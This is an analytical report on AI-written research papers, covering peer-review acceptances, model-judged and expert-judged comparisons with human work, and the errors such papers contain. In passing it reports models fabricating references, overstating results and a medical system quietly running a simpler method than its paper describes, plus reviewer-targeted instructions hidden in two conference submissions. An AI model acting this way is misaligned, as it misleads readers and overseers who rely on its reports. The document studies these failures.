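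Intology describes this as an AI system passing peer review independently. By its own account, Zochi chose the direction, designed and tested the method and wrote the text. Its staff did the following:

- They chose the general area, novel jailbreaking methods.
- They made the figures, formatted the citations and fixed small writing errors.
- They checked all the results and code over several rounds of internal review.
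- They wrote the rebuttal, the authors' reply to the reviewers' criticisms, without using Zochi.

The rebuttal and the checks matter more than the other jobs. A rebuttal can change a reviewer's score, and the AI Scientist team never had to write one because their workshop had no rebuttal stage. Because of the checks, reviewers saw only results that people had already confirmed. ICLR workshops had also accepted an earlier version of the paper, so Intology may have had reviewers' comments before it submitted to ACL.

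Yamada and colleagues do not count Zochi's workshop papers as fully automated, because people steered the experiments and drew the figures. Intology reports that the later version, which wrote the ACL paper, ran without people until the manuscript stage. Even so, the ACL paper is probably best compared to the work of a very capable junior researcher with careful supervisors. That is impressive for a 2025 system, but the system is closer to the "trustworthy co-author" that Tao predicted than to a machine whose work needs no checking.

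R&D World reports that an ICLR 2025 workshop accepted a full-length paper by an improved version of Carl, an agent from the company Autoscience. According to Yamada and colleagues, people wrote the related-work sections of Carl's papers and edited several other sections.

### Agents4Science 2025

Agents4Science was a one-day online conference in October 2025 for papers with an AI system as first author. In *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025), the organizers report 315 submissions, 62 of them incomplete. Three models reviewed each of the remaining 253. The 79 papers with an average score of at least 4 out of 6 then went to a human expert, who did not see the models' reviews. The organizers accepted 48 papers, or 19 percent of the complete submissions.

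The 19 percent acceptance rate only measures how the papers compared with each other, so it doesn't show that the standard was as high as at ACL, where the rate is similar. All the competing papers were also AI-led, and human reviewers read only those that AI reviewers had rated highly. Still, the accepted papers were not trivial. An economics professor who reviewed a simulation of job markets called it "a really interesting paper in a fast-developing area". The Agents4Science program also includes a difference-in-differences study of the effects of San Francisco's cut in towing fees for people on low incomes.

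The conference has unusually good data on human help because authors had to estimate the AI's share of the work at four stages: the hypothesis, the design and running of experiments, the analysis and the writing. Papers in which AI did at least 95 percent of the work at every stage made up 23.3 percent of submissions but 14.9 percent of acceptances. By a rough calculation from these percentages, the conference accepted about 7 of 59 such papers (12 percent) and about 41 of the other 194 (21 percent).

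Bianchi and colleagues suggest that better papers tended to have more human involvement. This seems plausible, but a gap as large as the one they found would arise by chance about one time in ten, and each paper's authors estimated for themselves how much of the work AI did. Papers in which AI did more than half of the work at every stage were about as common among the acceptances (55.3 percent) as among the submissions (56.7 percent). If human help made the difference, a modest amount may have been enough. People contributed most to the hypothesis and the experimental design, and left more of the analysis and writing to the models.

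Many authors complained that the models invented references and overstated results. The organizers used software to look up every reference on the web, and in about 56 percent of submissions it found no match for at least one. They also found instructions aimed at the model reviewers in two papers and accepted neither.

### Papers accepted in 2026

The clearest main-conference acceptance of 2026 is again from Sakana AI. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti et al., 2026) describes a successor to the AI Scientist that people can steer. The team used a development version for parts of a study of error diffusion, a way to train neural networks without the standard algorithm, backpropagation. ALIFE 2026, an artificial life conference, accepted the resulting paper as a talk. It was the only paper the team submitted, and people verified and edited it before submission. The team presents this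 as an acceptance for a "co-scientist", not for a fully automatic system, and relies on automated reviews for papers that the system wrote autonomously.

There are probably others, since Bianchi and colleagues note that researchers often hide how they use AI. Rules also keep fully AI-written papers scarce at some conferences. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference does not allow purely AI-written submissions, so a lack of such papers in its program is not evidence that they would fail review.

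Some venues now invite papers written by models. For example, a workshop at NeurIPS (2026) has a track for AI-led papers. Acceptance there will be hard to compare with acceptance in an ordinary track, for the same reason as at Agents4Science.

Other teams report results that resemble acceptance. Google's *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a fully autonomous system whose papers got higher average ratings than human-written papers from top conferences. The ratings came from two models, and the project page lists the averages as 7.5 out of 10 from one and 5.7 from the other. One of the two is ScholarPeer, the more lenient reviewer in the PaperOrchestra test.

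For the magazine IEEE Spectrum, the journalist Benjamin Skuse tested how AI-written papers fare in a journal's initial screening, with the agreement of the journal IEEE Access. According to *記者用AI產出兩篇科學稿，IEEE期刊預檢發現引用問題* (林, 2026), Skuse used free chatbots to write up an optics study that never took place. One screening tool flagged 12 fabricated references, and another could not verify 24. An optics specialist found that the manuscript looked professional but made some doubtful claims about the physics.

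Skuse had FARS produce the second manuscript from simulations it actually ran, then removed the note disclosing that an automated system had written it. The journal's editor found no fabricated references this time. But the paper relied so heavily on preprints that the journal would have rejected it, and the editor spotted meaningless labels in the charts that the screening tools had missed. Neither paper reached peer review. The test covered only one journal and two papers, and the editor knew about it. Still, a careful author could have fixed both failures in a few hours, so they don't show that the research itself would have failed.

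### How much of an acceptance is luck?

The 2021 experiment in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers covered about 10 percent of submissions. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 52 percent of the time. When one rejected a paper, the other accepted it 17 percent of the time. These figures fit an acceptance rate of about 25 percent, so with 1,000 papers the results would look roughly like this:

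| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 120 | 130 |
| First committee rejects | 130 | 620 |

The second committee rejected 52 percent of the papers the first one accepted. It would have rejected 75 percent if both had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, and none if they had agreed perfectly, so the result is closer to chance than to perfect agreement. Luck probably matters most for papers near the borderline, since the committees agreed on rejecting most of the weaker ones.

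This makes it easy to get an impressive acceptance by submitting many papers. Suppose a developer submits five different papers similar to ones that a NeurIPS committee has rejected. Each has a 17 percent chance with another committee, so the chance that at least one is accepted is 1 − 0.83⁵, or 61 percent. With ten papers, it is 84 percent.

Intology and Lange and colleagues each submitted only one paper, which avoids this problem. Their acceptances could still be partly luck, however, and a company whose only submission failed would have little reason to announce it. Luck affects rejections too, so the two rejected AI Scientist papers might have done better with different reviewers. Nobody has measured how noisy reviewing is at that workshop, and the noise level may differ from that of the main NeurIPS conference.

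A convincing test would need many papers. Suppose a conference accepts 25 percent of human-written papers and 15 percent of AI-written ones. Researchers would need to submit about 250 papers of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. At three reviews per paper, the AI-written papers alone would require about 750 reviews from people who had agreed to take part.

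## How do complete papers by models compare with papers by researchers?

A fair comparison between papers by models and papers by researchers needs hundreds of papers, more than volunteers can review, so some groups use a model as the judge. In the largest of these comparisons, articles from two leading economics journals beat AI-written papers about five times out of six. In another, AI systems ranked above 146 teams of researchers who had worked on the same question. The two studies compared the AI papers with human work of very different standards, and model judges may also favor model-written text. Comparisons with human judges are few and small. In the one most favorable to AI, a system's papers were rated about as good as published conference papers.

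### Project APE

Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation) is a University of Zurich experiment in producing economics papers without human help. The system had written about 1,000 papers by mid-April 2026. A Chinese policy researcher who read an earlier batch judged most of them to be at the level of a beginning graduate student.

According to a summary of Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*, Claude Opus 4.6 proposes questions about the effects of public policies, downloads public data, writes and runs the statistical code, and drafts and revises the paper. If it can't get the data for a question, it has to switch to another question and may not invent data. Eleven models from seven companies rank the ideas, audit the code and review the drafts in stages that imitate an advisor's comments, a theory check and referee reports. Software also scans the code for made-up data and tests whether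 the results replicate. Papers that fail these checks start the tournament with extra losses.

In the tournament, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, reads two papers and decides which is better. The lab wanted the judge and the model that writes the papers to come from different companies, in case models prefer their own work. The judge sees each pair in both orders, because a text's position can also affect a model's choice. According to *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026), the judge is told to reward credible methods and new questions that challenge conventional wisdom, even when the study finds no effect, and to mark papers down for weak methods and shallow analysis.

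The human benchmark is 43 articles from 2025 and 2026, with nine from the American Economic Review, one of the most prestigious journals in economics, and 34 from the American Economic Journal: Economic Policy. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) analyzed April 2026 data in which the human articles won 82.9 percent of their pairings.

The project also gives each paper an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, which depends on the strength of the opponents it has beaten. On April 13, the human papers averaged 1743 and the AI papers 1263. On the usual Elo scale, a 480-point gap means the stronger side wins about 94 percent of the time. That is higher than the raw win rate of 82.9 percent, but the raw rate depends on which papers happened to meet, and the two figures come from slightly different sets of papers.

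The project ranks papers by a more cautious rating, μ − 3σ, where μ is the estimated quality and σ is the uncertainty of the estimate. A paper with μ = 28 and σ = 1 gets 25, while one with μ = 30 and σ = 5 gets 15, so a new paper can't reach the top through a few lucky wins. The human papers averaged 27.8 on this scale and the AI papers 12.3. Part of that difference may reflect uncertainty, because with about 50 matches a day, a typical AI paper has a match only about once every ten days and its σ falls slowly.

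These figures come from papers written mostly with Opus 4.6. Anthropic has since released stronger models, including Opus 5.5, which Contaldi used.

### Ideas and execution

Li tried to work out whether the AI papers lose because they ask weaker questions or because they answer them badly.

To score the ideas, a model condensed each paper's abstract and introduction into a paragraph of 120 to 150 words that covered the question, the method and the claimed contribution but not the results. Two other models, which Li and two colleagues had trained on thousands of publication decisions, then estimated the probability that the idea belonged in a top-tier journal like the American Economic Review. The average probability was 47.1 percent for 41 human papers and 16.5 percent for 912 AI papers. Li left out two of the 43 journal articles because they were behind a paywall.

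Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite read each full paper and rated its execution from 1 to 5 on six criteria. The weighted average was 4.38 for the human papers and 3.84 for the AI papers. The last column of the table is calculated from Li's scores and weights.

| Criterion | Weight | AI papers | Human papers | Share of the execution gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification strategy | 25% | 3.69 | 4.41 | 33% |
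| Data quality | 15% | 4.03 | 4.85 | 23% |
| Econometric methods | 20% | 3.71 | 4.24 | 20% |
| Mechanism and external validity | 10% | 3.32 | 4.20 | 16% |
| Writing | 10% | 4.58 | 4.88 | 6% |
| Robustness checks | 20% | 3.91 | 3.98 | 3% |

The AI papers were weakest on mechanism, which means explaining why an effect occurs and where else it would hold. They lost more points overall on data and on identification (how a study separates a cause from things that merely happen alongside it), because those count for more. The data gap may be partly due to access, since the system can only use data it can download. Economists at universities can often get tax or hospital records that aren't online.

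The AI papers were about as good as the human ones on robustness checks. But the Chinese researcher had criticized the Zurich papers for this kind of test, and a model that scores a paper against a list of standard checks may have trouble telling a useful test from one included for show.

To compare the idea gap with the execution gap, Li converted both into Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of scores within the groups. The result was 2.23 for ideas and 0.90 for execution. Li then divided each value by their sum, which gave ideas a share of 71 percent and execution 29 percent.

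A paper's place in the tournament was more closely related to its execution score (a correlation of 0.40) than to its idea score (0.22), so the 71 percent idea share does not mean that weak ideas caused 71 percent of the AI papers' defeats. The share also depends on how Li combined the two idea-scoring models. Averaging their results made the idea gap, measured by Cohen's d, larger than with either model alone. If d for ideas had been 1.5, the idea share would have been 62 percent.

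A more basic problem is that the models that scored the ideas were trained on where papers were published, and the human papers all came from top journals. A model that had only learned to recognize the topics and phrasing typical of those journals would also produce a large gap between the human and AI scores. Most of the publication decisions used for training came from management research, not economics. One of the two models also put 22.9 percent of the AI ideas (about 209 papers) in the top tier, which is hard to believe.

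The line between ideas and execution is also unclear. Li describes the choice of identification strategy as part of the idea, but it has the largest weight in the execution score. Counting it under ideas instead would presumably make the idea share even larger.

Only seven of the 912 AI papers (0.8 percent) scored above the median human paper on both ideas and execution. If the two scores are unrelated, about a quarter of the human papers would do so, since half beat the median on each score. Seventy-six AI papers (8.3 percent) scored above the 25th percentile of the human papers on both, and about 64 percent of the AI papers beat the lowest human score on both.

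The AI papers also resemble one another. About 74 percent used difference-in-differences, compared with 24 percent of the human papers. The human papers also used randomized trials (10 percent) and instrumental variables (17 percent), a method that relies on an outside factor that affects the outcome only by changing the cause. Li thinks the pipeline encourages difference-in-differences by searching for policy changes, which suit that method. This would also limit the research questions, since many interesting ones don't involve a policy that changed in some places but not others.

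### Crowded topics

Zampa tested whether the AI papers do better on topics that economists have written a lot about. Such topics might be easier because a language model has seen many examples of such work in training and can follow the pattern.

The test turns each abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts on similar subjects end up close together. It then compares each tournament paper with about 1.67 million economics abstracts published since 2000 and finds the 100 nearest. The paper's score is the average of exp((s − 1)/τ) over these neighbors, where s is a neighbor's similarity to the paper (1 means their embeddings point in the same direction) and τ sets how quickly a neighbor's contribution shrinks as similarity falls. With τ = 0.1, the value is 0.37 for a neighbor with a similarity of 0.9 and only 0.05 for one with a similarity of 0.7. A paper scores high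 when many existing abstracts are very similar to its own.

Among the AI papers, an increase of one standard deviation in this score was associated with a gain of 45 Elo points (95 percent interval 7 to 83). A 45-point advantage raises the chance of beating an otherwise equal opponent from 50 to about 56 percent. The effect is real but small, less than a tenth of the average gap between the AI and human papers.

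It is less clear whether the writing model produces better papers on well-covered topics or the judge simply gives higher scores to papers on topics it knows. Zampa favors the first explanation because the human papers showed no clear effect, with a gain of 11 points (−34 to 56). But there were only 41 human papers, and the interval includes 45, so the effect could be just as large for them. The result is more surprising because the judge was instructed to reward novelty, although a paper on a crowded topic can still ask a new question.

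Zampa also points out that the human benchmark is unusual because journals had already selected the papers in it, while the models learned from a much broader mixture of economic writing. A fairer pool might include unpublished and rejected papers.

### When everyone gets the same question

In a 2026 Federal Reserve working paper by the economist Serafin Grundl, three AI systems and 146 teams of researchers did not choose their own topics. They all got the same data and were asked how DACA affected full-time employment, according to *When AI Beats Economists* (2026), a blog post by RM Compare, which sells software for comparing students' work. DACA is an American program that gives some immigrants who arrived as children protection from deportation and permission to work.

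Each team and AI system answered the question three times. In the first task, they could design the study almost as they liked. The second task set the research design but left many other choices open, and the third supplied cleaned data and a tightly specified framework.

The human results evidently come from an earlier project, reported in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein, Portner and McCarthy, 2025). The teams had enough freedom in the first task that the sample sizes they chose had an interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the values) of 295,187. That range fell to 29,144 in the second task and to practically zero in the third, but the estimated effects in the third task still had an interquartile range of 2.4 percentage points.

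According to Grundl's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists*, the AI systems and the human teams generally reached similar median estimates of DACA's effect, but the human estimates included more extreme values. The AI results also varied. According to RM Compare, repeated runs of the same model sometimes differed on whether the effect was positive or negative. Nobody knows the true effect, so the similar medians don't show that either group was right.

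Grundl then had models review the submissions, which consisted of code and a written report. Each reviewer compared groups of four, one by a human team and one from each AI system, and all three reviewer models judged the same 300 groups. Their average rankings came out in the same order:

1. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex
2. GPT-5.3-Codex, also in Codex
3. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code
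4. The human researchers

The reviewers were GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the first two were also judging their own work. This probably didn't decide the result, because Opus ranked itself below both OpenAI systems, and Gemini, which had no entry, agreed with the other two reviewers.

The humans also came last in the third task. Everyone had the same cleaned data by then, so better data preparation can't explain the AI systems' lead in that round. That left mostly the remaining statistical choices, the code and the report to judge. The models may well have been better at these, but a judge's preference for model-style reports would also matter most here.

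### Why the two results differ

Claude Opus 4.6 lost most of its pairings with journal articles in one study and ranked above the 146 teams in the other, so the strength of the model can't explain the different results. The studies differ in who chose the question and in the standard of the human work. The NeurIPS experiment by Kirgis and colleagues is a useful third case.

| Study | Who chose the question | Human benchmark | Judges | Result |
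|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project APE | the AI system | articles from two leading journals | one model | human papers win 82.9% of pairings |
| Grundl | people | 146 teams doing a set exercise | three models | human teams rank last |
| Kirgis and colleagues | people | researchers behind two NeurIPS submissions | the same researchers | both AI papers fail |

Giving an agent the question removes what Li considers the AI papers' biggest weakness. It also makes the task easier because someone has already established that the data can answer the question. An agent that picks its own question can choose one that nobody cares about or that the public data can't answer.

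The choice of human papers for comparison matters at least as much. The American Economic Review publishes only a minority of the papers submitted to it, and those have usually been through seminars and several rounds of referee comments, often over years. Grundl's teams were completing an assigned task and had much less reason to polish their reports. They are probably closer to typical working economists, while the economists in the APE benchmark represent the top of the profession.

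We can't tell how much each difference contributed, because both changed at once. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents were given good questions and still failed, which suggests that a good question isn't enough. But the experiment's human graders were not blind and knew the problems unusually well. A cleaner test would give an AI system the question and data of a forthcoming journal article, then compare the system's paper with the article. This would keep the high standard and remove only the choice of question.

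### Do model judges favor model-written text?

The evidence that models favor their own writing comes mainly from short texts. In a 2024 experiment, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng had models compare their own summaries of news articles with summaries from other sources, and the models tended to prefer their own. When the researchers trained models to be better or worse at recognizing their own writing, the preference grew stronger or weaker accordingly.

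In a 2025 experiment, Walter Laurito and colleagues found that models prefer model-written text in general. Models had to choose between two products, two scientific papers or two films after reading a person's description of one and a model's description of the other. They picked the item with the model-written description more often than people did. The comparison with people matters because, if people had liked the model-written descriptions just as much, those descriptions might simply have been better.

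Neither experiment used whole papers, and the models are now old. The evidence from research manuscripts is less direct. In the PaperOrchestra test, model judges rewarded rigid formatting that human researchers didn't value. Experts gave the FARS papers low scores, but this shows only that the automated reviewer was lenient. A reviewer that overrates every paper equally can still rank them correctly.

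Model judges also make mistakes about research that are unrelated to style. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites several 2026 studies in which model judges disagreed with experts about novelty, did worse than experts at comparing ideas and rated unsound ideas as sound.

Grundl's order alone doesn't show that the AI work was better, because a small bias in the judge would be enough to produce it. Suppose the human and AI submissions were equally good, but the judge preferred an AI submission to a human one 60 percent of the time. In a group of four, a submission's expected rank is 1 plus the number of rivals expected to beat it, which is 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8 for the human team and 1 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.4 for each AI system. Over 300 groups, the humans would almost certainly have the worst average rank.

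If the judge in Project APE has the same bias toward model-written papers, the journal articles would have won even more than 82.9 percent of the time with an impartial judge. This makes the APE result more convincing than Grundl's, but a model judge may also have reasons to favor the journal articles. They may be longer, and model judges often prefer longer texts. Zampa notes that earlier versions of the articles may have circulated online, so the judge could have been trained on them.

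Blind rankings by economists of even 50 of Grundl's groups would show whether the human teams really did the worst work.

### Medical papers with expert judges

In *Towards a Medical AI Scientist*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had human judges compare full papers. Their system resembles the AI Scientist but specializes in medical AI. It draws its ideas from both medical and technical literature, and its manuscripts include statements on the data's origin and ethical approval.

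Ten experts rated 20 papers without knowing which were by the system and which were by researchers. Each expert had published as a first author on AI in healthcare for more than five years. All the papers were about classifying diabetic retinopathy (damage that diabetes does to the retina) from photographs of the back of the eye. The researchers' papers came from the conferences ISBI, BIBM and MICCAI, a leading meeting on medical image analysis.

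The experts scored the papers from 1 to 5 on novelty, reproducibility, coherence, clarity and coverage. The system's papers scored about the same as the human ones on the first four. They scored slightly lower on coverage, which includes the range of datasets and rival methods tested (3.44 against 3.68, a difference of about a third of the standard deviation of the scores).

Wu and colleagues also scored all the papers with the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated system that follows ICLR's criteria. Their system's papers averaged 4.60, compared with 4.86 for MICCAI, 4.06 for BIBM and 3.74 for ISBI. In the abstract, they conclude that their papers approach MICCAI quality and consistently surpass those from the other two conferences. The automated scores support this much better than the experts' scores, which they describe only as broadly in line with all three. The model judge again rated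 the model-written papers more favorably than the human judges did, at least in comparison with ISBI and BIBM papers, but a study of 20 papers can't show that this is generally true.

The experts' verdict is still the best evidence so far that complete papers by a model can pass for professional work. The main reservation is that the task was easy. Classifying these photographs is a standard problem with public datasets and many published methods to adapt, the kind of problem on which AI systems should do best according to Zampa's findings. The developers also picked the human papers themselves. People chose the medical problem, so the experts weren't testing whether the system could find one worth working on.

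The experts also judged manuscripts, which don't reveal everything that happened in the experiments. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their system sometimes designs methods so complicated that the code implements a simpler version without flagging the change, so the experiment doesn't match the plan. An expert reading a clear and coherent manuscript may not notice that part of the method is missing. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the system's methods don't yet perform as well as the best existing ones. Its experiments succeeded on the first run in 86 to 93 percent of cases, but success meant only that the training ran to the end, the error fell and the software saved a working model.

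The system also had a paper accepted at ICAIS 2025, a conference on AI scientists that accepted 36.8 percent of its 114 submissions. As with Agents4Science, acceptance there is a much weaker test than acceptance at one of the three conferences in the comparison.

### Choosing what to work on

IdeaTaste, the November 2026 benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, directly tests the choice of problem and method. It compares research proposals, not finished papers, with the work that researchers later published.

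The benchmark covers machine learning systems, code generation, world models (models that predict how an environment will change) and automated research. For each area, Zhong and colleagues limited the literature to work available by the end of 2025. Agents running on six models searched this literature and wrote over 90,000 proposals. The researchers compared these with more than 11,000 human-written papers from the same areas that appeared between January and August 2026. Because these papers include ordinary work as well as outstanding work, they represent a field's normal output much better than 41 journal articles do.

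The main score measures how well the agents' ideas match those of the human papers. A model summarizes each paper or proposal under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each human paper, software finds the five most similar proposals, and a model judge checks whether any of them matches the paper on each heading. Matches count for more on headings where human papers rarely match each other. The weight is −log₂ p, where p is the share of human papers that match another human paper on that heading. For example, if 80 percent match on the type of contribution and 5 percent on the research plan, the weights are 0.32 and 4.32.

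Human papers don't match each other very well either. They score about 10.5 to 13.9 percent when compared with other papers in their field. The agents averaged 18 percent of this human level, or a raw score of about 2 percent. They did a little better at citing the same literature, reaching 26 percent of the human level.

The agents could find the topics that researchers were working on and often picked the same problems, but they were much less likely to choose the same concrete approaches or research plans. This adds to Li's account of weak ideas, since a paper on a good problem is still weak if its plan is poor.

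Without guidance, the agents also tended to propose the same ideas repeatedly. Idea diversity is the weighted share of a proposal's content that no similar proposal repeats. In automated research, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 13 percent when it knew only the field's name and definition, while the human papers scored 88 percent. Its score rose to 63 percent when it received assigned topics and could look at earlier proposals. Assigning topics takes little effort and seems to reduce repetition a lot, but it did little to bring the ideas closer to researchers' work. Generating more proposals also did little, as populations up to 17 times larger leveled off far below the human papers.

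Several of the six models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, are their makers' smaller and cheaper ones, so the best models of late 2026 might do better. But the two models trained before 2026 matched more human ideas than the newer ones, even though the newer ones might have seen some of the 2026 papers in training.

To test whether AI proposals that matched no human paper were excellent new ideas, Zhong and colleagues asked experts to rate proposals and 2026 papers without knowing which came from a model. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. The proposals that matched no human paper got the worst ratings, so most of them were probably weak.

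The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. A published paper describes a project that worked well enough to write up, usually after its authors had changed the plan. Researchers' first proposals would be a closer match, but few are public.

Expert ratings of ideas can also be too generous to models. In the experiment with 49 specialists in language processing, the models' ideas seemed more novel than the specialists' own. According to Zhong and colleagues, later work found that this advantage shrank once people carried out the ideas.

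## What errors do these papers contain, and what does it take to find them?

Papers by models contain most of the kinds of errors found in papers by people, along with fabricated references, which used to be rare. Software can now catch many of these errors, and in mathematics it can check a whole proof. Finding the rest still usually takes a person who reads the source or the code behind a sentence. Even a very accurate model leaves a few errors in a long paper.

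### Five kinds of error

Fabricated references appear when a model writes citations from memory. They are hard to spot because they usually have the right format, a believable date and the names of real researchers. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026) cites earlier studies in which models invented 30 to 69 percent of their biomedical references. Models that look up each reference before using it invent far fewer.

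A model that looks up its references can still cite a real paper that doesn't support the claim. Suppose a draft says that naps improve memory in older adults, and the model cites a trial that found this in students. A quick check will miss the error because the paper exists and is on the right topic. Writing before searching encourages this error, because a model looking for a paper to support a finished sentence can easily pick one that is only on the same subject. The AI Scientist, for example, searches for papers to cite after it has a draft, and a model writes a justification for including each one.

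A model can introduce wrong numbers whenever it copies figures from a table into the text or rewrites a passage that contains them. A model that has no results may also fill a table with made-up placeholders for the author to replace. The Next Web reports that arXiv now bans authors for a year if they submit obviously unchecked text, and that its examples of such text include leftover placeholder data.

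A paper can describe something different from what its code does, because the model writes the two at different times. In the medical system that Wu and colleagues built, the program sometimes ended up simpler than the plan. If a model then writes the methods section from the plan, the paper describes an experiment that was never run. Yamada and colleagues list incorrect implementations of the main idea, experimental mistakes and duplicated figures among their system's common failures.

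A paper's conclusions can also claim more than its results support. Suppose a new method scores 81.9 percent on one dataset and the old one scores 81.2, but repeated runs of the same method differ by 0.8 points. An abstract that says the new method "consistently improves accuracy" is unsupported, even though every number in the paper is correct. Models probably learn to overclaim from published papers, which mostly report successes.

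People make all of these errors too, but they normally fabricate references on purpose, whereas a model does it without any intent to deceive.

### The *Lancet* audit

Topaz and colleagues published their audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026. It covers 2,471,758 open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 18, 2026, and it worked in four steps:

1. Software extracted 125.6 million references and kept the 97.1 million that carried a PubMed identifier, a number that points to one record in the main biomedical database.
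2. It compared each reference with the record for that number and flagged those that didn't match.
3. Filters removed formatting problems, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, separated likely fabrications from harmless differences such as shortened titles.
4. Software searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A title that appeared in none of them counted as fabricated.

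The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The twelvefold increase often cited in news reports is in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in late 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. The share of papers containing fabricated references rose about tenfold.

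Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries without knowing how the software had classified them, and found that its precision was 91 percent. About 3,700 of the 4,046 references are therefore probably fabricated. Nobody measured how many fabrications the software missed, and the number could be large. The audit left out the 23 percent of references that had no PubMed identifier, which include books and websites. A work that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so the audit could include an invented reference only if it carried another paper's identifier.

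The audit can't show that a model wrote any particular reference. Topaz and colleagues name two other possible causes, misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell manuscripts to researchers). The timing does point to AI, because the rate rose most sharply from mid-2024, as AI writing tools spread, according to NZ Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature*. If other causes had stayed at their 2023 level, they would explain only about a tenth of the affected papers in early 2026 (277/2,828). But paper mills may have grown too, and they can also use models.

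The audit also doesn't give an error rate for papers written with AI, because it doesn't record which authors used a model. If a fifth of the authors in early 2026 used one, and all the fabrications came from them, the rate among their papers would be about 1 in 55. The fifth is an assumption. If the share were two fifths, the rate would be about 1 in 110.

Most affected papers have one or two fabricated references, but some have many more. In HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*, Topaz describes a paper in which 18 of the 30 references were fake. Other papers had already cited some of the fakes. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4 percent of the flagged papers remain uncorrected.

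### Accepted conference papers

Fabricated references also appear in papers at machine-learning conferences, whose researchers use models heavily. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, announced that it had found about 100 fabricated references in roughly 50 of the more than 4,800 papers it scanned from NeurIPS 2025. That is about 1 percent, nearly five times the biomedical rate for 2025. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because GPTZero also counted citations that garbled the titles or authors of real works, most of which would have counted as ordinary errors in the *Lancet* audit. GPTZero also has an interest in finding many fabricated references.

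These papers had all passed peer review at one of the most selective conferences in the field. The organizers replied that a wrong reference doesn't necessarily invalidate the rest of a paper. This is true, but a reference that nobody looked up suggests nobody read the source either.

Fabricated references are probably far more common in papers where models do most of the work, since more than half of the submissions to Agents4Science had at least one reference that software couldn't match. Software can also fail to match real references, so this overstates the number of fabrications.

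### Two hundred claims

A research paper can easily make 200 claims that a reader could check, counting each number, citation and description of a method. Suppose a model gets each claim right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that a paper has no errors would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent, and the average paper would contain two errors.

| Accuracy per claim | Average errors in 200 claims | Chance of no errors |
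|---|---|---|
| 82.3% | 35 | practically zero |
| 95% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

The top row shows the accuracy of the best deep research system in *DeepResearchEval*. To have a 95 percent chance of writing an error-free paper, a model would need to get about 99.97 percent of its claims right, or roughly one mistake in 3,900 claims.

The independence assumption is wrong because many claims depend on the same table, program or misread source, so errors tend to come in groups. Suppose the 200 claims form 20 groups of ten, and the claims in a group are either all right or all wrong. If each claim is still 99 percent likely to be right, the average paper still contains two errors, but the chance of an error-free paper rises to 0.99²⁰, or 82 percent, and a paper with any errors contains about 11 on average. Real papers probably fall somewhere between this case and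 full independence. Grouped errors are easier to find, since checking any one of the ten claims reveals the problem, but they are also more likely to ruin the conclusion.

Spot checks work badly when errors are few and scattered. If two of the 200 claims are wrong, a reader who checks 20 at random has only a 19 percent chance of finding at least one. Checking 100 raises that chance to 75 percent, but the chance of finding both is only 25 percent. At five minutes per claim, checking all 200 would take almost 17 hours. Starting with the claims on which the conclusion depends makes sense, though this only helps if the reader can identify them.

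### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

Mathematics is different because the proof checker Lean can do much of the checking. OpenAI's October 2026 release tested how far this helps with a large amount of machine-written research. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the 722 manuscripts it released covered 372 results. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing effort per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time.

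Leech and colleagues estimate that this would cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. By their count, OpenAI describes 63 percent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so outsiders can't study how most of the proofs came about.

A single sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three of the manuscripts a day later, Retraction Watch reported. Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier of mathematics.

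None of the three withdrawn papers came with Lean code. Among the remaining 719 manuscripts, 300 main results (42 percent) have a complete Lean proof, according to the OpenAI count that Signal Desk gives. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, puts the share with at least some Lean code at around 45 percent.

A complete Lean proof shows that the formal statement is true, but a person still has to check that it is the statement the paper claims to prove. The post on Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean uses its type for natural numbers, which includes zero, and the resulting statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept that statement as well formed but reject any proof of it.

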